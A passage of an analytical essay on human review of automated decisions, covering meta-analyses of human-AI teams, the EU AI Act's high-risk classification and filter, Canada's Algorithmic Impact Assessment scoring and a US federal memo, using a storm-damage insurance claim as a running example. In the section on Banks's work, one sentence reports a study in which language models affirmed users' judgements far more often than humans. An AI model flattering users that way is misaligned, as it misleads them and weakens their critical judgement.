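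All of this predates most research on generative AI, so it could easily be out of date. *AutoAnalysis*, an update published by the same three researchers in October 2026, covers only generative systems. AI agents search for new studies, read them and extract the numbers, and the analysis grows as papers appear. The October run included 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second estimate rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 estimate, so the apparent worsening may be noise, but there is no sign that newer AI has closed the gap.

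The update also found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, such as by handling different parts of the task. AI explanations, which had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These are correlations across very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat them as ideas to test. For the storm claim, these findings suggest letting the system check the policy and the handler judge the roof, instead of having both assess the whole claim and the handler make the final decision.

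The experiments behind these averages mostly count every mistake equally, while a law on high-risk AI is meant to prevent the mistakes that ruin someone. A handler who wrongly overrides the AI on thirty small claims and correctly overrides it on twenty others has made the average worse, but may still have done good if the twenty included families left without a roof. The pooled results cannot show how often this happens, but given those results, anyone who says it does has the burden of proving it.

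### False security and misplaced blame

Green thinks human review that catches few errors does harm, because the promise of oversight makes people willing to accept systems they would otherwise reject. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, and about whether its use was fair to defendants. It relied on judges' discretion to address these concerns and required a list of warnings to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that the score is useful only if it changes sentences, and then it must be good enough to do so. He thinks the court should have examined the tool's quality and whether an algorithm should affect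 a sentence at all.

Oversight also lets an organisation praise a system while distancing itself from it. Austria's employment service cited objectivity and precision when defending an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When the public objected, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

When something then goes wrong, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Green draws on Elish's work, as do Gaube and colleagues. If the insurer wrongly refuses the roof claim, its records show a handler's name and the time of the click, but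 they are less likely to show who decided to leave the roofer's estimate off the screen.

This weakens the argument from answerability at least as much as the one from accuracy. The homeowner was supposed to get someone who could answer for the decision, but instead gets someone who is blamed for it, while the managers who chose the system and set the quota stay out of sight. Green argues that this would be a problem even if reviewers reliably caught errors.

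Moving the human to a later stage does not solve the problem either. Human intervention on request costs far less than reviewing every case, but Green points out that people must know they can ask for it and have the means to do so, and that they may suffer the harm while they wait.

Green proposes two stages of "institutional oversight", rather than banning government algorithms or letting them decide alone. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm in the decision at all, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This order seems right, though it would be demanding for public bodies, which may have no staff able to test whether the oversight works. The proposal also allows for cases where human review succeeds. Green's evidence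 was about how people usually perform, and the bird experiment and the Allegheny staff show that some reviewers do improve on the machine.

### Testing the reviewer

Several proposals from 2026 treat the human reviewer as a part of the safety system that can fail like any other. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, calls for direct tests of human review, including its timing and the ways it fails. Gaube and colleagues, whose fields include computer science, psychology and law, consider oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

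Their framework contains questions that an organisation can answer one by one. The monitoring questions are whether overseers have the right information, whether they can detect the signs of trouble in it, and whether they interpret those signs correctly. The intervention questions are whether overseers are able to act and whether a workable action exists at that moment. The handler who saw only a two-line summary lacked the information. A handler who sees the photographs but mistakes wear for storm damage is misinterpreting the signs, and a better screen will not fix that.

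The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, others look for patterns and have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. This addresses the problem in the JRC result, since people who look for patterns can see discrimination that is invisible in a single file. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This was useful to discover, but the exercise did not measure whether using the template helped anyone catch more errors.

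Measuring whether reviewers catch errors need not be difficult. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases that the trainer knows to be wrong, and an insurer could also add such cases to the ordinary queue. A handler who lets through fifteen of twenty planted errors is not catching enough. A high rate of agreement with the system proves little either way. Without such tests, as Bauer notes, an outsider can observe only procedure, such as whether the company appointed and trained someone, and that is a poor guide to whether the person can do the job.

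The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary of the JRC experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, setting clear guidelines on when to override, and continuously monitoring the results. These are sensible responses to the finding that people are not very selective about when they override, but the experiment did not test any of them.

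*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) criticises most such designs for being built around one professional facing one machine. Banks argues that expertise develops between people, so oversight depends on how professionals deal with each other, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. A handler unsure about moss on a roof might once have asked a colleague, but a confident score can make the question seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and worries that people who get used to this will tolerate less criticism from colleagues. Her proposal is harder to turn into a checklist, though letting handlers discuss difficult claims would take little effort.

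### Accountability without a person in every loop

Financial regulators have also come to doubt the requirement as the use of AI grows. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, February 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that the model was under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into firms' core processes. Firms have an interest in saying so, since reviewers cost money. But *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that in May, executives of the Bank and of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop.

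In June, members of an AI consortium that the Bank of England runs with the UK's financial conduct regulator raised the same doubt. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical in all contexts. They suggested more use of methods such as wargaming, in which a firm works through how a system might fail before it does. The members came mostly from banks and technology companies, and their views do not indicate future policy, according to the minutes.

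The FSB set out its position more fully that month in a consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which retains a role for human review. It gives the example of health insurance claims, where a person might approve every decision because accuracy matters more than speed. The experiments suggest that this reasoning is too quick, since a human approver improves accuracy only under certain conditions. The paper recognises some of these conditions. It says that reviewers need the ability, authority and *incentive* to intervene, and that firms should reward the quality of their decisions, study when they override the system, and investigate anyone who approves everything. The FSB holds that the firm and the individuals responsible remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

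Holding the people at the top accountable answers Elish's objection better than putting a reviewer on every file. They choose the system, set the quota and design the screen, so they can prevent most of the errors, and a regulator can hold them to account for the pattern of refusals as well as for single cases. Being accountable also gives them a reason to find out how good their reviewers are.

Making a senior manager answer to a regulator for the whole claims operation does much less for the homeowner. That manager has never seen the roof and cannot say why moss under the tiles outweighed a roofer's estimate. The FSB lists customer appeals as one form of oversight and gives disputed loan refusals as an example. For the roof claim, an appeal would mean a handler who has the photographs and the power to pay, and whom the homeowner can reach without first learning that an algorithm was involved.

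## How the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses

The storm-claim system is not high-risk under the EU AI Act because the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out home insurance. Article 14 therefore does not require anyone to design the system for human oversight, however many valid claims it refuses. The homeowner can still invoke the GDPR if a machine alone refuses the claim. If the same company sold software that set the premium for the homeowner's life insurance, that software would be high-risk, because Article 6 classifies systems by their purpose rather than by how much harm each one does.

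### Regulated products and the list in Annex III

A system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through the safety law for products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I to the Act, or be such a product itself. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

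The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed this route. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In a surgical robot, software that halts the arm when it meets unexpected resistance is a safety component, but software that only dims the display to save power is not. Machinery is now largely outside the AI Act. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

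The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned |
| Employment | Selecting job applicants, managing staff |
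| Essential services and benefits | Judging eligibility for public benefits, scoring credit |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting courts, influencing elections |

The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that this list is closed, so working in one of the eight areas does not make a system high-risk unless Annex III names the specific use. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph is not listed, because it only confirms who they are. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, that is remote biometric identification, which is listed. An accounting firm's use of AI to detect money laundering is not listed, because the firm is meeting its own legal obligations and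 not acting on behalf of the police.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but the Commission issued a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a software vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July, a month longer than planned, and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online checklist, still referred to a draft in September, so some of the examples below may change.

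### The provider's stated purpose

Both routes apply only to AI systems, meaning software that infers from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. A rule that compares a claim with a €5,000 limit makes no such inference, so on its own it would probably fall outside the Act. The Act does cover the system that reads the photographs and produces the confidence score.

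Classification depends on the intended purpose, as the provider describes it. The provider must classify the system before it reaches the market, and a system can be high-risk even if no customer ever uses it in the high-risk way. Foreseeable misuse is not part of the intended purpose. Two companies could sell identical text-ranking programs, one for job applications and the other for customer feedback, and only the first program would be high-risk.

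This gives providers a reason to describe their products vaguely, which the European Commission tries to prevent in the draft. If a provider presents a system as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission presumes that its purpose includes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the marketing suggests they are included. By the Commission's reading, an assistant that is sold "for every decision in your business" and shown ranking CVs in an advertisement is high-risk, even if its terms forbid hiring decisions.

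The presumption could cover many general AI assistants, since companies advertise them for almost anything. A provider can avoid it by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials. An employer that uses the assistant to rank job applicants anyway has changed the assistant's purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider normally has to help such an employer with technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to show that a system it did not build meets the high-risk requirements, perhaps without being able to inspect it. This exception permits the situation Punzi and colleagues worried about, in which employers get too little information from a model's maker.

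### The filter and its four conditions

A system whose purpose appears in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk label through an exemption in Article 6(3), known as the filter. The idea is that some systems work close to a serious decision without materially influencing it. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
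3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. There is no separate test of how dangerous a system is, so a provider cannot argue that its CV-ranking system deserves an exemption because it is accurate. The filter is not available for regulated products.

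The Commission illustrates the procedural condition with visa files. A system can scan each file, convert it into text, sort the documents into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as useful or less useful, hides some of them, suggests next steps or assesses the applicant's credibility. Although the visa officer still makes the decision, an officer who sees the itinerary marked "less useful" may never read it, in which case the system has influenced the outcome.

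The exemption for completed work applies to AI intended to "improve" that work, a word lawmakers chose over "review". For example, a consultancy's managers might decide on promotions, write their reasons and assign ratings, and then use an AI writing assistant to tidy the language and flag wording that could be biased. The assistant would qualify for the exemption. A system does not qualify if it checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one, or if its changes alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned.

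The condition on patterns allows AI a larger role. A benefits office could have a system compare completed eligibility checks with earlier decisions in similar cases and flag those that differ. An official then reviews the flagged cases, considering both the system's finding and the evidence behind the original assessment. The system may not propose outcomes in live cases. Such comparisons could help find discrimination, which reviewers can rarely see in a single file.

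A preparatory task comes before the assessment and supplies only general material for it. A system that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines qualifies because it does not analyse the case, but it would not qualify if it recommended an outcome for the applicant. The Commission applies the same distinction to chatbots that help officials decide on benefits. A chatbot that looks up an applicant's age is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk.

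Systems that summarise documents are harder to classify. The Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. This relies on the official having time for that review, which the handler of the roof claim did not have. A summary that omits a document, such as the roofer's estimate, can influence a decision at least as much as a label that marks the document "less useful", but only the label makes a system lose its exemption. The Commission would be more consistent if it required providers to show that officials read the reports.

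### When profiling rules out the filter

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work.

A system can use personal data without profiling anyone. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them. The visa system that files documents into folders handles personal data without evaluating the applicant. A customs system that uses a consignment's route, description and method of payment to estimate whether it breaks the rules is evaluating goods rather than a person.

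Profiling rules out the filter even when the person profiled is not the one the decision affects. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company uses AI to detect departures from its usual recruitment decisions and to evaluate the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. Detecting departures alone might have met the condition on patterns, but the filter does not apply because the system also profiles the recruiters. A company that wants to use this condition to look for discrimination therefore has to compare decisions without evaluating the people who made them, even though it may need to identify a biased recruiter.

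Credit scoring can rarely pass the filter, because a credit score is meant to evaluate a person's finances and reliability. The same goes for most software that ranks job applicants. The tools that pass are mainly those used alongside such systems, for tasks such as translation, document sorting and data entry.

### Self-assessment and registration

Providers apply the filter themselves, and no authority has to approve the result in advance. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must document the system's intended purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. An authority can ask for this document at any time. If an exemption is valid, the high-risk duties do not apply to the provider or to any company that uses the system.

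The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. After the Commission proposed changes to the registration rules in November 2025, the EU kept this duty in the final text but removed two items from the information that providers must submit. It described registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

A provider has an interest in finding its own system exempt, but authorities can re-examine the classification, order corrections, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules. The Commission also encourages companies to check the database for AI systems they buy. An insurer or employer has good reason to do so, because otherwise it may learn only from an investigation that its staff should have been overseeing the system.

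However, the database misses systems whose providers wrongly conclude that they are not on the list. A provider that accepts that its system's purpose is listed but claims an exemption must document that claim and register the system. A provider that concludes that the purpose is not listed has neither duty. If it is wrong, authorities have no database entry to question, so the error is harder to find than a wrongly claimed exemption.

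### Reviewers, components and agents

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the duty of human oversight follows from the high-risk label. Otherwise a provider could avoid the duty to enable oversight by promising that a human would be present. A system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is therefore high-risk even though a case handler makes the decision. Human involvement can only help to show that a system meets one of the filter's conditions, for example because the system merely prepares people's work.

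Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to a bank that employs capable reviewers and gives them time, but the bank's scoring system remains high-risk under the AI Act. Keeping that classification seems sensible given the evidence on reviewers, since a provider selling a system cannot know how well its customers' staff will check the output.

In one example in the draft, an AI system checks applications for sickness benefit for irregularities and signs of fraud, and a case handler takes over each application it flags. The Commission considers the system high-risk even though it refuses nobody, because flagged applicants face extra scrutiny, delay and possible refusal. A system that only works out which office or official should assess an application is not high-risk. For public benefits, a routing rule can therefore be a high-risk use in its own right if an AI system picks cases for review because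 they look suspicious.

Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. Suppose a lender uses one program to extract an applicant's income from payslips, another to sort their spending into categories, and a third to combine the results into a score. The first two might qualify for an exemption on their own. Together, the three materially influence a decision about a person, so the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. A part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of an individual case.

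This rule is important for agents but may be hard to apply to them. An agent can use a translation tool, a search tool and a credit model in one task, then choose a different combination for the next. Its provider has to classify the agent and its tools as a whole before sale, when nobody yet knows every combination the agent will use. The safest course is to treat the whole as high-risk if any likely combination serves a listed purpose.

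### Loans and insurance

Finance is a useful example because the same company often runs some systems that the Act lists as high-risk and others that it doesn't. The table follows the European Commission's draft.

| What the system does | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Scores a person for a mortgage | Yes |
| Scores a company from its accounts | No |
| Assesses an owner who backs a loan to their company | No |
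| Scores people only for leisure or travel loans | No |
| Sets interest rates using a score from another system | No |
| Scores people and sets their interest rates in one process | Yes |
| Mainly detects forged identity documents or payslips | No |
| Prices health or life insurance for individuals | Yes |
| Decides health-insurance claims | No |
| Prices home or car insurance | No |

Scoring a person for a mortgage is high-risk because the score can determine whether they can get an essential private service. The Commission regards a service as essential if people need it to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. Loans, mortgages, bank accounts and payment services qualify, but share dealing, premium credit cards and special loans such as those for leisure or travel do not.

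The exclusion of leisure loans probably has a limited effect. A provider that relies on it must be able to show the authorities that its system is solely for non-essential services. Few lenders would want a separate scoring system for holiday loans, and a system that covers both holidays and mortgages is high-risk. The exclusion for companies is likely to matter more. Someone who guarantees a loan to their company could lose their savings because of a bad assessment, but the Commission regards the company as the main beneficiary, so it leaves the system off the high-risk list.

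In insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health policies. The Commission includes private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions, and policies that pay off a loan if the borrower dies. A system that decides whether to offer someone health cover, on what terms and at what price, is therefore high-risk, but a system that decides claims on that cover is not.

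The Commission reasons that deciding whether a claim is valid under the policy, or how much to pay, is different from assessing risk or setting a price. It acknowledges that the outcome might affect the customer's enjoyment of the insurance, but does not think this brings the system within the listed use.

One objection is that a refused claim can do far more harm than a higher premium. A pricing error of €40 a month costs a customer €480 a year. If a claims system wrongly refuses to cover a €30,000 operation, the loss equals more than sixty years of that overcharge, and it comes when the customer is ill and may be unable to wait for an appeal. Customers can compare premiums before they buy a policy, but once they are ill they cannot switch to another insurer on the same terms.

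The Commission's wording also gives the objection some support. Its explanation of risk assessment includes decisions on whether to "deliver" insurance services, and it mentions effects on the performance of a contract as a reason for the high-risk label. A system that helps a public authority decide whether someone is eligible for healthcare is high-risk, but a private insurer's system that decides whether to pay for the same treatment is not, although the patient may need the money just as badly.

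One fair reply is that Annex III lists "risk assessment and pricing", and guidelines cannot add a use to a closed list. Another is that a customer with a policy can sue the insurer for payment, whereas someone who was refused a policy has no contract to enforce. The first reply is persuasive as a reading of the text, but the second is weaker because an ill customer may need payment before a court decides. The exclusion therefore seems legally correct, though it seems to rest on a wrong judgement about where people are most likely to suffer serious harm.

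A system that manages complaints about decisions on loans, or on health and life insurance, is also not listed as high-risk, as long as it does not itself evaluate creditworthiness. A private health insurer could therefore use AI to refuse a claim and then to handle the complaint without the Act's high-risk duties applying at either stage. If no person had a real influence on the refusal, the customer would have to rely on the GDPR to reach a person.

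### How the Commission can change the list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. Under Article 7, the new use must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, 2026).

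To judge this, the Commission must consider eleven criteria. They include how widely companies use the systems, how much harm has already occurred, and whether the people affected depend on the outcome or are in a weak position relative to the company. The Commission must also consider how easy the outcome is to reverse, and it may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Other criteria include the system's benefits and whether EU law already offers effective redress other than claims for damages.

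When the Commission decides whether to list a use as high-risk, it also considers whether a person can override the system. Human involvement can therefore affect which uses are listed, but not whether a system belongs to a listed use. Reviewers often miss errors, so the Commission should ask for evidence that they do override the system when it is wrong, not just that they can.

The Commission reviews the list every year. When it adopts a change, Parliament and the member states' governments each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three months. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. The Commission can also add or modify conditions in the filter if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk,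 and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deleting it is necessary to maintain protection.

The use of AI to handle health-insurance claims looks like a strong candidate for addition to the high-risk list. It falls within an existing area of the list, since the Commission already regards private health insurance as an essential service. Patients depend on the outcome, know less than the insurer and may suffer lasting harm from a refusal. The Commission would still need evidence that these systems pose at least as much risk as the pricing systems already listed.

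Home-insurance claims would be harder to add to Annex III, because the Commission would first have to accept that home insurance is an essential private service. Housing already counts as one, and a family that cannot afford to repair its roof may lose the use of its home. But most refused storm claims are for smaller losses, and Annex III cannot treat them differently because it lists a use as a whole.

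## How Canada scores systems and the United States tests their effect

Canada's federal government scores each system instead of listing high-risk uses as the EU does. Each department fills in a questionnaire about its own system, and the score determines how much people must be involved in the decisions. The rules apply to about 97 federal institutions but not to private companies, so they would not cover the storm insurer. If a Canadian department running a storm relief fund used a similar system to decide who gets a grant for a new roof, it would have to complete the questionnaire and publish the results before the system handled real applications.

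### Which systems the Canadian rules cover

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019, sets rules for systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that score applicants, summarise their files or sort those files by complexity, even if an officer makes the final decision.

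Besides AI, the directive covers simple rules that staff have written, provided the rules replace or assist someone's judgement. It does not cover a check that applicants are at least 18 where a regulation requires one, because that check leaves nothing to judge. Whether it covers the relief fund's routing rule depends on who set the $5,000 threshold. If a regulation required an official to see every request above that amount, the rule would only carry out the law and the directive would not apply. If the department's staff chose the figure from experience, the directive would probably apply.

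The directive does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also excludes systems from before April 2020 unless a department has changed them significantly since.

### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire, which is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It has 65 questions about risk, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated in May 2026. The answers add up to a "raw impact score" of at most 169 points.

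| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The impact questions cover the system's possible effects on people's rights, health and finances, and how long those effects last. They carry less than a third of the points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with the maximum score for impact and no other points would score only 31%, which falls in the second-lowest of four levels. In practice, a system that decides about people would nearly always get some points for using personal data as well. But a department can't tell from the total alone whether its system could seriously harm someone or just has complicated inputs.

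Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask how the department manages the risks, for example by keeping audit trails or testing for bias. If the department earns at least 80% of these mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score to get the final score. Otherwise, the final score is the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

| Level | Score | Can the system decide without a person? | Who must approve the system |
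| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | Yes | Nobody |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Yes | Nobody |
| III, high | 51–75% | No, a person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | No, a person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The last two columns follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024. The government amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to improve transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The extent of human involvement still depends on the system's impact level.

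### How one mitigation point can remove the human

Suppose the relief fund's system has a raw score of 88, which is 52% of 169 and puts it in Level III, where an official must make the final decision on every application. The department has 61 mitigation points, just short of the 61.6 that make up 80% of the maximum, so it gets no deduction. If it then adds one small safeguard and reaches 62, the deduction lowers the score to 74.8, or 44%, and the system drops to Level II.

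Under the 2024 text, the system may now refuse applications without human involvement. The department no longer needs its deputy head's approval, and its staff no longer have to complete training courses, although a wrong refusal still leaves a homeowner with an unrepaired roof. The department must still explain each refusal to the applicant and either have at least one qualified expert review the system or publish its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

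Any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99 can drop from Level III to Level II this way. The drop requires 62 of the 77 mitigation points, with no partial reduction for fewer and no further reduction for more. A department can reach 62 without earning any points for consultation, which is worth only 10.

The 80% and 15% figures seem arbitrary, although any cut-off separates cases that are nearly alike, and this one at least gives departments a reason to add safeguards. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), a comparison of such assessments, criticises them because the Canadian government gives no evidence for either. The deduction also gives credit for audit trails, which make errors easier to trace but not less harmful. It would make more sense to base the requirement for human review on the raw score and use mitigation to decide whether the system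 is ready to launch.

The Treasury Board Secretariat says that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change the level, and that only a new assessment can. But departments must complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and the second result is final. A department whose system is rated Level III the first time therefore has months to collect the missing mitigation points.

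### Who fills in the questionnaire

Departments assess their own systems. For *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), Kaye interviewed two members of the Treasury Board Secretariat team responsible for the tool. Departments did not have to work with the team, but one of them, Benoit Deshaies, suggested that assessments were more robust when they did. IT staff had often completed the early assessments, and Deshaies thought people without a background in law or human rights might be ill-equipped to do them.

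The tool also makes it easy to see how each answer affects the score. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several such tools, noted that the Canadian website calculated scores in real time as people answered. This helps teams understand their results, but it also shows a less honest team which answers to change to lower its score.

A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but it makes a system look safer when the unanswered question is about risk. If the relief fund's team doesn't know the answer to one risk question and avoids four points, its raw score falls from 88 to 84, which is just under 50% and puts the system in Level II without any mitigation. Teams know least about the harm their systems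 could do at the design stage, when the first assessment is due. Requiring them to pick the highest-scoring option for unknown risks would give them a reason to find out.

The directive does provide some checks. Departments must consult their lawyers and may have to produce evidence for their answers on request. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes. Kaye reports that the immigration lawyer William Tao had long sought analyses of how the immigration department's tools affect different groups. When the department published one along with an assessment of a tool for youth work permits, lawyers learned that travel history and country of origin affected how it categorised applicants.

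### Sorting visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) produced nearly half of the 22 assessments that Canadian departments had published by 2024. One covers a system for visitor visas. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, says the department began using the system in 2018 for online applications from China and India. In January 2022, IRCC updated its models for those two countries and added a third for all other countries.

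An application goes through the following steps:

1. The system sorts it by complexity. Routine applications include some from people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).
2. If the application is routine, the system can approve its eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the conditions for the visa.
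3. An officer then checks admissibility, which means looking for anything that bars the person from Canada, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. The officer can reopen the question of eligibility.
4. If the system does not approve eligibility, an officer assesses the whole application.

The system can neither refuse an application nor recommend refusal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment and an expert review by Canada's National Research Council. The assessment put the system in Level II, so the directive would have allowed less human involvement than IRCC uses. But IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two other tools that can give final approval without an officer, one for electronic travel authorisations and the other for emergency travel from Ukraine.

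The visa system uses decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the trees because they were easier to explain. The review dates from 2018, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), so it predates both the directive and the model for the rest of the world.

IRCC rated the system's impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that it only sorts applications and approves some of them. The department used the same reasoning for a similar tool that handles work permits for people already in Canada. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) lists the points for each answer about that tool, under an older version of the questionnaire. IRCC said the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four points. It chose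 "little to no impact" in four areas (rights, equality and privacy, health, and economic interests), which added one point each. Connecting to other IT systems added four points, as many as those four answers combined. The tool received a raw score of 52, a mitigation score of 35 and a rating of Level II.

IRCC's reasoning works for people whose eligibility the system approves, but it is less convincing for everyone else, because sorting also affects who looks at an application and how closely. In a similar case involving sickness benefits, the European Commission counted extra scrutiny and delay as reasons for treating a system as high-risk.

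Das and colleagues compared the assessment with Reddit posts in which applicants tried to work out why their applications had failed or stalled. One described a friend who had reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada. An officer refused the friend a transit visa, partly because the money was insufficient. Another applicant, who was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth but feared that a second refusal would hurt their later chances. Only about 5% of the 3,227 posts came from groups specific to visitor visas, and people who post about a visa are more likely to have had trouble with it. The posts cannot establish that the sorting system caused any refusal or delay, but they suggest that "little to no impact" describes the software alone better than the process it is part of.

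It is harder to establish whether the officers provide a real check. According to the assessment, they see neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis, which should help them reach their own view. But an officer who has to assess a whole application can probably guess that the system did not approve it. IRCC says it trains officers not to treat this as a reason to refuse.

New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* (2026) quotes immigration lawyers who are less confident. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application. If that is right, officers have little more time than the claims handler with 400 files a day. She also thinks officers look for reasons to refuse once a file has been flagged as high-risk, although she has seen such language in their notes in only a handful of thousands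 of cases. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them. They receive written reasons for a refusal and can go to court or ask IRCC to reconsider, but by then they are contesting the officer's decision.

A useful test would be to give officers a random sample of unsorted applications and compare their refusal rate with the rate for similar applications that the system had passed on for full assessment. IRCC already checks whether officers agree with the work-permit tool's approvals, which can reveal wrong approvals but not whether officers treat the remaining applicants more harshly.

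### The American test of a "principal basis"

*Memo 25-21* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells US federal agencies to ask how much a decision relies on AI and how much the decision matters, rather than add up points or rely on a closed list. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a *principal basis* for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or access to things such as housing, insurance, credit and government services.

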